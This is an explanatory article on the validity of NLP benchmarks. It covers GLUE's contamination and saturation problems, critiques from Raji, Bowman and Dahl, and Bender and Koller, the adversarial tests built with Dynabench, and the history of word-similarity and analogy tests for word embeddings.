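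These methods need access to the training text, which most developers keep private. An alternative is to hide a word in a test example and ask the model to supply it; a high success rate can suggest that the model has memorised the examples. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this on MNLI, Qwen recovered 56% of the hidden words, but many of those words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair, so Qwen could have copied them. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the example, Qwen recovered 29%.

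### What a contaminated score can show

Finding test examples in the training text does not prove that they raised a model's score. One check is to compare the model's accuracy on the whole test with its accuracy on the clean examples, which are those not found in the training text. If a model gets 90% of 200 contaminated examples and 80% of 800 clean ones right, its overall accuracy is 82%. Contamination may have added two points, or it may have added nothing if the contaminated examples were easier.

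*Lost in Inference* reports the effect of contamination on two models its researchers trained, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Contamination made almost no difference to their NLI scores, even though much of MNLI overlapped with the training text. The smaller model's result means little, because the model did no better than guessing on MNLI, so there was no inflated score to detect. The larger model's result is better evidence, but it applies to only one collection of training text.

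If the test labels were in the training data, a high score does not show whether the model solved the task or remembered the answers. A low score is still informative, since the model failed even though it had seen the answers. If only the raw text leaked, a high score is better evidence of ability, particularly on NLI, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate. The best remedy is to test the model on examples written after its training ended, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did. The models' high accuracy on those examples cannot come from memorised test items.

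### Where researchers still use GLUE

Most current uses of GLUE compare methods on small models. These comparisons avoid some of the problems with prompts and contamination, because the methods usually start from the same pretrained model and use the same training examples.

One use is to test new encoders, which are models like BERT that turn text into vectors and do not write. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned four encoders with the same settings, including these three:

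| Model | CoLA | MRPC (F1) | RTE | STS-B (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 56.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 58.8 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 89.9 |
| ModernBERT, smaller version | 58.9 | 84.1 | 58.7 | 89.2 |

ModernBERT is several years newer than the other two, yet it trails RoBERTa by 12 points on RTE. This doesn't show that ModernBERT is a worse model, because different training settings might suit it better. Its developers also emphasise speed and long texts, neither of which GLUE tests. GLUE is a reasonable way to check that a new encoder can handle short texts, but it is a poor basis for choosing one to search long documents.

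GLUE is better suited to testing methods that fine-tune only a few parameters. The best-known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a table of parameters *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With *B* at 768 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 768, LoRA trains only 12,288, about 2% as many. Researchers can use GLUE to check whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning of the same model on short classification tasks, but GLUE doesn't test whether LoRA can teach a model to write well or learn new facts.

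*Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026) trains a small network and a simple classifier on a language model's word vectors. It uses only 20,000 training examples each for QQP, QNLI and MNLI. Methods trained on the same data can be compared fairly, but their scores are not comparable with those on the GLUE leaderboard.

Other researchers use GLUE to compare training techniques, and the gains are often small. *G-Loss* (2026), which proposes a new way to measure errors during training, reports that BERT's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 92.10% to 93.32%. This gain of 1.22 points is barely larger than 1.02 points, the smallest gain that Card and colleagues estimated the SST-2 test set could reliably detect. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) compares training strategies for a small version of GPT-2 on all nine tasks, including WNLI, whose flawed split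 can cause a model to score well below chance.

GLUE is also used to check whether changing a model has damaged its general language ability. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method for changing what a trained model knows, and runs this check with a set of mostly GLUE tasks, though it mistakenly lists MMLU as a GLUE task. A large drop in scores would be a clear warning, but steady scores are weaker evidence that the ability is intact, since a model can do well on several GLUE tasks without using everything it knows about language.

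BabyLM, a research competition, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Its main limit is 100 million words, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion, and a smaller category allows 10 million. Part of the evaluation has involved fine-tuning models on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. At about 30 words per pair, MNLI's full training set contains nearly 12 million words, more than the smaller category allows for pretraining. If a team in that category fine-tuned on all of it, the model would see more than twice as much text, and its score would be a weaker measure of what it had learned in pretraining. Limiting the number of fine-tuning examples makes the test fairer.

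## Whether a high score shows language understanding

A GLUE score summarises a system's answers to test questions. Getting from those answers to a statement about language understanding takes several inferences, and each one needs its own evidence. In educational testing, Michael Kane and others assess the validity of such inferences, not of the test alone. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this approach to AI benchmarks. For BERT and MNLI, the inferences could run like this:

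| Starting point | Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's 86.7% on MNLI's matched test set | BERT would do about as well on more examples made the same way | A large, representative test set that BERT has not trained on |
| Accuracy on examples made MNLI's way | BERT is good at NLI | Similar results on NLI examples from other sources, including some where surface cues mislead |
| Good results on NLI and the other GLUE tasks | One ability underlies them all | Results that rise and fall together across these tasks, and less so with tests of other abilities |
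| An ability shared by the GLUE tasks | BERT understands English in general | A definition of understanding, tasks that cover its parts, and good results on tasks outside GLUE |

MNLI supports the first conclusion well, because its matched test set has about 10,000 examples. WNLI, with 146, supports the equivalent conclusion poorly.

The second conclusion is the problem for BERT. Reynolds explains the general problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", where an emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. The two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but make different predictions about the next emerald examined after that date.

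When an MNLI premise contains all the hypothesis's words, the correct answer is usually "entailment". A model can therefore score well on these examples either by recognising entailment or by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap in this way. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of HANS, a dataset built to expose such shortcuts, and BERT mostly followed it there. Collecting more MNLI examples in the same way would have done little to show whether a model was recognising entailment or using the shortcut.

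Reynolds's main point is that two inferences can each have good support and still not join up:

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $\text{Warr}(C)$ means that inference $C$ has enough support for its purpose, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means making inference $C_1$ and then $C_2$. The two can be combined only if the conclusion of $C_1$ is the starting point of $C_2$, with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of invented content because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

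BERT's GLUE score averages the results of separately fine-tuned copies of the model, so no single network has shown all the abilities that go into the average. The copies share their pretraining, so the score is much better evidence that this pretraining is a good starting point for many tasks than that any one network understands English.

### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to the last inference in the table. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

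They argue that GLUE and ImageNet, a well-known image collection, resemble this museum. Their case against GLUE has several parts:

- Any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time, while general language understanding has no such limits.
- Nobody chose the tasks systematically. They don't map out the skills that understanding requires, and they leave out pragmatics, which is how people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.
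- The tasks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. A person can reuse the first on almost any text, but the second has no end.
- Understanding also involves modelling what another person is thinking, which text-only tasks cannot test thoroughly.

The argument from finiteness proves too much. School exams and reasoning tests are finite as well, and some of them are reasonable measures of broad abilities. They work because their makers chose the questions to cover the ability and then checked the scores against other evidence. The complaint about unsystematic selection is therefore the stronger one, and it fits what GLUE's makers did. (Raji and colleagues say that GLUE's tasks came from about 30 proposals by other researchers. That was SuperGLUE. GLUE's makers picked existing datasets that they thought the field already accepted, which is hardly more systematic.)

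Whether this refutes what Wang and colleagues claim for GLUE depends on which of their claims is meant. When they compare GLUE with a more ambitious benchmark, they write that GLUE rewards good performance on "a circumscribed set of tasks". Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show this much, and that testing whether knowledge from one task carries over to another is a sensible and fairly well-defined aim.

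But the GLUE paper begins by calling the human ability to understand language general, flexible and robust, and the benchmark's name is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. A year later, the SuperGLUE paper described GLUE as designed for "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding". The objection does apply to that description, and even more to Microsoft's announcement in January 2021 that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result "marks an important milestone toward general AI", which Raji and colleagues quote.

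Wang and colleagues concluded from the launch results that general systems needed improvement. This is a much safer inference than concluding from a high score that a system understands language. A system that understood English should be able to do most GLUE tasks, so failing them is evidence against general understanding, even if they test only a small part of it. This assumes that the labels are right and the system knows what they mean.

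### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Raji and colleagues want to replace general benchmarks with narrower tests and other kinds of analysis, while Bowman and Dahl want to repair the benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task, such as answering questions about a text, from a benchmark, which tests performance on the task using particular texts and a particular metric. There is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully, but they propose four criteria.

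If a benchmark is valid, a system that clearly beats another on it should also be better at the task. At a minimum, the examples must reflect the full range of language in the chosen domain, plausibly test every relevant skill, and be free enough of artifacts that a system cannot approach human scores without those skills. A clear improvement on the benchmark should also come with a similar improvement on any other valid test of the same task and domain, which other researchers can check.

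GLUE falls short here. MNLI has strong artifacts, and the gains from training on it did not carry over to HANS.

Bowman and Dahl attribute unreliable labels to careless mistakes, unclear instructions and real disagreement between readers. GLUE has all three. The first two are fairly easy to prevent with several annotators per example and a trial run. For the third, test makers can drop ambiguous examples, ask systems to predict how people's answers will divide, or write questions with one debatable answer and several absurd ones. For example, people may disagree about whether a burrito is a sandwich, but it is clearly the right answer if the other choices are a bicycle and a hat.

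A test must have enough statistical power to detect differences that matter. QQP and MNLI are large enough to detect improvements of the size researchers typically claimed, but WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 are not.

A benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. In Bowman and Dahl's example, the word embedding for "Keisha" is further from "lawyer" than the embedding for "Scott" is, so a system that uses these embeddings will probably reproduce a racial and gender bias. GLUE has no test for this. SuperGLUE requires teams to submit answers for Winogender, its gender bias test, but Bowman and Dahl found that most papers with SuperGLUE test results left the Winogender score out. One of their suggestions is to show teams only a combined score, so that no team can leave out a poor bias result.

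In 2021 Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language understanding task met all four of their criteria. They also described problems with every usual source of examples. Few naturally occurring texts come as a premise and a hypothesis. Experts tend to write about phenomena they already study. Crowdworkers produce many easy, repetitive examples, though small changes can help. Paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words improved the quality of the data in OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset.

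### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Another way to make harder tests is to collect examples that current models get wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, propose doing this continuously. In their NLI task, which grew out of ANLI, collection works roughly as follows:

1. An annotator sees a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The annotator writes a hypothesis that fits the label and tries to make the model choose a different one.
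3. If the model gets it wrong, other people check that the annotator's label is correct.
4. Researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and start another round.

Kiela and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly and exaggerate what models can do. They consider the worst case more interesting than the average case, because a system that deals with people in a critical setting has to cope with difficult input. Their evidence was striking at the time. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI could not get past 50% on the second and third rounds of ANLI, and GPT-3, given a few worked examples, was barely better than guessing. (These results are now history. In 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 77.9% on ANLI with no worked examples.)

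Bowman and Dahl share the complaint about ordinary benchmarks but reject this remedy. A model's failure on an example does not make the example a good test, and a dataset made only of failures leaves out every skill the model already has. It can also favor models that are different rather than better. If annotators write 1,000 valid examples and the test set keeps only the 100 that model A gets wrong, model A scores zero, and a model that gets more of the 1,000 wrong can still score higher by getting some of those 100 right.

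| Model | Errors on all 1,000 examples | Errors shared with model A | Score on the 100-example test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 40% |

Model C makes the fewest mistakes, but model B scores highest by a wide margin because its mistakes differ from model A's and the test leaves out most of the examples that B gets wrong.

Kiela and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. For the fourth round of NLI collection, they used two models with different designs, so that the examples would depend less on the faults of a single model. This helps, but the test still omits whatever both models can do. Tedeschi and colleagues add that large numbers of adversarial examples can give rare events too much weight.

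*Dynabench* also describes a different measure, how often people can fool each system. This avoids the problem in the table because people search for each model's own mistakes. Bowman and Dahl accept a similar approach. They would use ordinary benchmarks for frequent testing and hold occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid examples that each system fails. The two sides disagree less about attacking models than about turning the resulting examples into a fixed test for other models.

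A falling error rate also needs careful interpretation. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes 20 rounds of NLI collection with 550 hypotheses per round. Workers fooled a fixed model at a fairly constant rate, but when the researchers kept updating the model, workers fooled it less and less often. The updated model may have become better at inference, or it may have learned the kinds of tricks these workers tend to use.

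### Form, meaning and an octopus

Even a benchmark that met all of Bowman and Dahl's criteria would not settle the dispute over the word "understanding". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

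By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

*E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, so *M* consists of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A person who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out that the speaker wants a particular window opened. Bender and Koller argue that expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn *M*, because intents concern things outside language.

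Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, without ever seeing the things the words refer to. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

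Today's chatbots give much more sensible answers to such requests. This weakens the story as a forecast but does not settle the argument, because developers usually train these systems on human feedback, and often on images, as well as on text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that connects language to something else.

It is hard to say whether any behaviour could prove Bender and Koller wrong. They consider translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their argument, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A critic could reply that they could say the same of any task a text-trained system masters. They do predict, however, that a text-trained system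 would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Bender and Koller's argument also has limited relevance to GLUE, because it concerns systems trained only to predict text, and BERT is also trained on labelled examples before it is tested on a GLUE task. The label "entailment" gives information about how two texts are related in meaning, so Bender and Koller accept that a good enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from NLI data. They also call SuperGLUE a step in the right direction, because a system that captured meaning should do well on many tasks.

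On a behavioural view, in the tradition of Alan Turing's imitation game, a system understands language to the extent that it can do what people who understand language can do. On another view, it must also reach the right answers through the right kind of internal process. John Searle argued that behaviour is not enough, using a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books.

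| View of understanding | What a high GLUE score could show |
|---|---|
| Recovering what a speaker means to communicate about the world | The system has learned some relations between texts that depend on meaning. No GLUE task requires it to connect a word with an object. |
| Doing what people who understand can do | The system has part of the ability, as far as the tasks are a fair sample and surface cues do not explain the score. |
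| Having the right internal processes | Very little by itself, since different processes can give the same answers. Researchers would have to examine the network as well. |

GLUE is most informative under the behavioural view, but even that view requires evidence that a model behaves well outside the test, so the inferences at the start of this section are no easier to make.

### Defining an ability by its relations

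Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, looks for a way to test abilities without first settling what goes on inside a model. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, not for reasoning as a whole.

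The alternative is to use a nomological network, an idea that goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between an ability, the tasks that make it up, and other abilities. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, which in one well-supported theory of human intelligence includes tasks such as completing sequences and solving logic problems. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory and, in Freiesleben's example, should be independent of emotional intelligence.

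Researchers first define the network, then derive the tests from it. They write a test for each task, check that two independently made tests of the same task agree, and combine the tests into a score for the ability. They then compare the score's relations with the expected ones.

Nobody drew up a network like this for GLUE. Such a network would surely have predicted that MNLI and RTE results correlate, since both are NLI tasks. But among one group of sentence encoders, MNLI results correlated far more closely with sentiment results than with RTE results. One of the tests or the theory could be at fault, or the encoders could have been too similar for the comparison to work. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature.

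The method is difficult to apply to language models because the network for human abilities may be wrong for machines, as Freiesleben acknowledges. Another difficulty is that general ability alone can produce most of the expected positive correlations, so predictions about which abilities should not go together are more revealing.

Porada found comparable problems in tests of coreference, which involves working out which expressions refer to the same thing. WNLI and SuperGLUE's WSC both test a form of it. Definitions of coreference vary between datasets, and so do the rankings of the same models. Language models did better than older systems on standard tests, but often failed when the context changed slightly in ways that should not trouble a person. Porada and a colleague published part of this work as *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*. A high WSC score therefore shows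 success on Winograd-style questions, but is only weak evidence of skill with pronouns in general.

### GLUE against a modern checklist

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their review of 445 benchmarks. The recommendations appeared seven years after GLUE, so it was not designed to meet them, but they are useful for checking what GLUE's makers did and did not do.

| Recommendation | Does GLUE follow it? |
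|---|---|
| Define the ability | No. The paper describes human understanding in three adjectives but does not define what the score measures. |
| Measure only that ability | No. Surface cues and labelling conventions also affect scores. |
| Use representative examples | Mostly no. The makers chose from existing datasets and did not sample from a defined range of language. |
| Explain the limits of reused data | Partly. The paper describes the conversions and WNLI's flaw, but not the artifacts in MNLI's training data. |
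| Prepare for contamination | Partly. The makers withheld test labels, though some were available elsewhere. |
| Use statistics to compare systems | No. The results have no error bars or significance tests. |
| Analyse errors | Yes. The diagnostic set exists for this purpose. |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Partly. The paper gives reasons for its design and compares it with earlier benchmarks, but does not test whether scores predict performance elsewhere. |

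GLUE is not unusual in this. Few of the reviewed benchmarks used statistics to compare systems, and 42.6% took at least some of their data from older benchmarks. About half offered evidence of validity, but that share is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured users' needs better. The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

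In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and misleading because nobody has shown what they measure. They call the missing step systematisation, a term from earlier work by Hanna Wallach and colleagues. It means turning a broad idea, such as mathematical ability, into a precise definition for a stated purpose before building a test. GLUE's makers went straight from the broad idea of language understanding to the datasets.

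The criticism of the missing step is fair, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A benchmark may be valid even if no one has shown that it is, and one that fails to measure understanding may still be useful for other purposes.

### Ranking with a flawed benchmark

GLUE's defenders can argue that it ranks methods correctly even if its scores do not accurately measure language understanding. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues cite the research GLUE inspired as a sign that it was useful for comparing general methods, even though it had stopped being a good measure of progress towards understanding. Despite their objections, Raji and colleagues credit GLUE with being the first effective demonstration of BERT's success.

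The defence works only if the flaws affect all systems about equally. Suppose surface cues reveal the answers to 30% of a test. Model X uses the cues and gets all of those examples right, but only 70% of the others. Model Y doesn't use the cues and gets 76% right on both parts. Model X scores higher overall, 79% to 76%, although model Y is better where the cues are missing. So a ranking also needs evidence of validity, as Bowman and Dahl's first criterion implies, though less than a claim about understanding needs.

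Large differences between methods on GLUE are much more trustworthy than small ones. BERT led averaged GloVe vectors by 21.6 points on GLUE and by 24.7 points on SuperGLUE. But copies of BERT with nearly equal MNLI scores differed widely on HANS, and when GLUE launched, the highest-scoring system was not the best on the diagnostic set. Porada also found that coreference datasets rank models differently, which is another reason not to rely on the ranking from a single test.

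Rankings also become less reliable the more a benchmark is used. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, the methods that suit it survive, even if nobody cheats. The QNLI ranking trick spread through the leaderboard this way.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist classifying irises, but someone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want at least 99%.

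## How word embeddings were tested before GLUE

Researchers usually want to know whether a new set of word vectors will improve a working system, such as one that finds names in news text. In an extrinsic evaluation, they put the vectors into such a system and score the result. An intrinsic evaluation tests the vectors by themselves, for example against people's ratings of how similar two words are.

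Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, write that the field relied heavily on similarity ratings because it had no standard extrinsic tests and because comparing vectors with ratings is quick and takes little computation. The intrinsic score was a proxy for usefulness, so its value depended on predictive validity, meaning that vectors with better scores had to produce better systems.

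### Word similarity

A word similarity test works like this:

1. People rate pairs of words, and the test's makers average the ratings for each pair.
2. A program calculates the cosine between the two vectors in each pair.
3. The program ranks the pairs by rating and by cosine, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

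Here *n* is the number of pairs, and $d_i$ is the difference between pair *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. This invented example compares two sets of vectors, A and B, with ratings from two groups of people. One group rated how related the words are, and the other rated the similarity of the things the words name.

| Pair | Cosine, A | Cosine, B | Relatedness rating | Similarity rating |
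|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 0.81 | 0.78 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| coffee, cup | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| car, train | 0.52 | 0.59 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| coffee, train | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A ranks the pairs in the same order as the relatedness ratings, so its correlation with them is 1. Compared with the similarity ratings, two pairs are each off by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. B has a correlation of 1 with the similarity ratings and 0.8 with the relatedness ratings. Which vectors score higher therefore depends on whether the raters thought they were rating relatedness or similarity.

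In WordSim-353, probably the most popular of these tests, raters gave coffee and cup a higher score than car and train. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) trace this to the instructions, which asked for a "similarity score" but defined 0 as totally unrelated and 10 as very closely related. Vectors that correctly represent coffee and cup as dissimilar therefore score lower on such a test.

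Hill and colleagues built a dataset of 999 word pairs to separate similarity from relatedness. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind, so the words in each pair were associated to some degree. They then added 99 unassociated pairs. The instructions to raters gave cup and mug as synonyms, and car and tyre as words that are related but not very similar. Five hundred people rated the pairs, and after exclusions every pair had at least 36 ratings.

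The newer test, SimLex-999, was much harder than WordSim-353. In a comparison by Bin Wang and colleagues (not the GLUE team), similarity scores from word2vec vectors had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings in WordSim-353 but only 0.40 with those in SimLex-999.

WordSim-353 also had a saturation problem like GLUE's. One system's cosines had a correlation of 0.71 with the averaged human ratings, higher than the usual human standard of 0.61, which was the average correlation between two annotators. This comparison favored the system, because averaging removes much of the individual raters' noise and makes the ratings easier to match. When Hill and colleagues compared each annotator with the average of the others, the human figure rose to 0.76, slightly above the system's.

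Other problems affect similarity tests in general. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* that ranking all pairs in a single list requires deciding whether dog and cat are more alike than banana and apple, a question that hardly has an answer. They also found that vectors contain a lot of information about how common a word is. A simple classifier using GloVe vectors could tell rare words from frequent ones with nearly 100% accuracy when the cut-off was 1,000 occurrences or fewer. In another set of vectors, a word's place in a list of nearest neighbours depended strongly on its frequency. Cosine similarity therefore partly reflects word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

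*A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) reports that most of these datasets also had no separate test set. Researchers could adjust their vectors until the score on the published pairs went up.

### Analogies

The other popular intrinsic test came with word2vec. It has 19,544 questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?" If *a* is to *a\** as *b* is to *b\**, the step from *a* to *a\** should be roughly the same as the step from *b* to *b\**. The standard method, 3CosAdd, takes the first step, adds it to *b* and looks for the nearest word:

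$$b^* = \underset{b'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos(b',\ a^* - a + b)$$

"Argmax" means the word *b′* in the vocabulary that gives the highest value. When all the vectors have length 1, this is the same as choosing the word with the highest value of cos(*b′*, *a\**) − cos(*b′*, *a*) + cos(*b′*, *b*). One very high cosine can then make up for a poor one, so a word may win just by being close to *b*. *Intrinsic analysis for dual word embedding space models* (2020) refers to this as "soft-or" behaviour. An alternative, 3CosMul, reduces it by multiplying. It gives every candidate word *x* a score and chooses the word with the highest one:

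$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\cos(x, a^*) \times \cos(x, b)}{\varepsilon + \cos(x, a)}$$

The small number ε, usually 0.001, prevents division by zero.

Here are some invented vectors for "banana is to bananas as car is to what?":

- banana: (8, 1, 1)
- bananas: (8, 1, 3)
- car: (1, 8, 1)
- cars: (2, 8, 0)
- road: (4, 7, 0)

The step from banana to bananas is (0, 0, 2), and adding it to car gives (1, 8, 3). The cosine between this point and car is 0.97, compared with 0.93 for cars and 0.87 for road, so the method returns "car" instead of the correct answer, "cars". 3CosMul also returns "car", with scores of 1.05 for car, 0.93 for cars and 0.86 for road.

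In practice, researchers exclude the three question words from the candidates. With "car" excluded, both methods return "cars", which the test counts as correct. But these vectors do not represent the plural as a consistent step, since the third number rises by 2 from "banana" to "bananas" and falls by 1 from "car" to "cars". The answer is correct only because "cars" is the nearest remaining word to "car".

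*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) shows that this matters for real vectors too. When the question words were allowed as answers, the nearest word was *b* for 93% of the questions and *a\** for another 5%, so accuracy could not have been much above 2%. When they were excluded, accuracy was 60%.

A person would also rule out the question words, as Linzen grants. The objection is to what researchers concluded from the score, which was that vectors encode relations as consistent steps. To test this, Linzen tried some methods that ignore the step:

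- Returning the nearest neighbour of *b* got 70% of the plurals right.
- Going in the opposite direction, from *a\** to *a*, still got 45% of the plurals right.

If the steps are consistent, reversing the questions should not change accuracy, because a reversed question uses the same step. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on questions about American cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% on questions about well-known capitals and their countries. Many cities share a state, so their steps cannot all be the same. This does not explain the drop for capitals, because each country has only one.

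The baselines also change which vectors look best. Linzen compared three sets of word2vec vectors that differed in their window, the number of neighbouring words used in training. The vectors with a window of two words on either side had the lowest accuracy, 53%, but beat the nearest-neighbour method by 42 points. The vectors with a window of ten scored 58% but beat that method by only 33 points. The two-word vectors therefore provide the best evidence of consistent steps.

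The overall score is also skewed toward the larger categories, because each question counts equally. Capitals of the world make up 23% of the questions, while pairs like boy and girl make up less than 3%.

### Extrinsic tests and their cost

Common extrinsic tests include part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on), chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases), named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) used the first three in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. Their network reads the vectors of five neighbouring words and predicts a label. They kept the vectors frozen so that differences between them would be easier to see.

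Testing word embeddings on a task takes far more computation than testing them on word similarity. A similarity test on 353 pairs requires 353 cosine calculations, whereas Chiu and colleagues had to train 27 networks to test nine sets of vectors on three tasks, each network on more than 200,000 labelled words. Bin Wang and colleagues added English-French translation, which took 100,000 training steps for each set of vectors. Task-based tests also need people to label the data. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, give the resources needed for retraining as a reason for wanting a good intrinsic test, although they consider intrinsic scores to have little value unless they are tied to a task.

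Extrinsic scores also depend on the network and the task, not only on the vectors. Bin Wang and colleagues classified the same film reviews with two types of network. Vectors from a method called Dict2vec gave the lowest accuracy of six sets, 62.7%, with a network that processes the review word by word. The same vectors gave the second-highest accuracy, 88.9%, with a network that detects short patterns of words. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* states more generally that the quirks of individual tasks can lead to contradictory results.

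### Whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones

Schnabel and colleagues trained or collected six kinds of word vectors, all built from nearly the same text and with 50 numbers per word. They ran 14 intrinsic tests on the vectors, including similarity and analogy tests, and two extrinsic tests.

| Vectors | Average of the intrinsic tests | Chunking (F1) | Sentiment (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
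| GloVe | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |

Schnabel and colleagues report no correlations, but the rankings in the table imply that the intrinsic average has a correlation of 0.94 with sentiment and only 0.06 with chunking. They conclude that no single task can serve as a proxy for an embedding's general quality.

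The chunking scores differ by at most 0.22 points, so some of their order could be due to chance. Still, C&W, an early neural method, was significantly better than word2vec at chunking, even though it did far worse on the intrinsic tests. The 0.94 for sentiment is less impressive than it looks, because the two weakest methods did badly on nearly everything. A classifier that used simple word counts instead of vectors scored 88.90, well above all six methods.

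Chiu and colleagues found that scores on word similarity datasets can correlate negatively with performance on downstream tasks. They trained nine sets of word2vec vectors on 3.8 billion words, changing only the context window, from 1 word on either side to 30. The table shows rank correlations for four of their similarity datasets.

| Similarity dataset | Chunking | Named entities | Part-of-speech tagging |
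|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In the full comparison, six of the eight datasets correlated negatively with all three tasks. Chiu and colleagues note that picking among these vectors at random would have been better than choosing by any of the six.

They attribute this to the confusion of similarity with relatedness. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of one word gives "discovers" the neighbours "scientist" and "star", which indicate its grammatical role. A larger window adds "telescope", which indicates the topic. Larger windows therefore make the vectors of related words more alike, which raises scores on WordSim-353, but blur the grammatical information needed for tagging.

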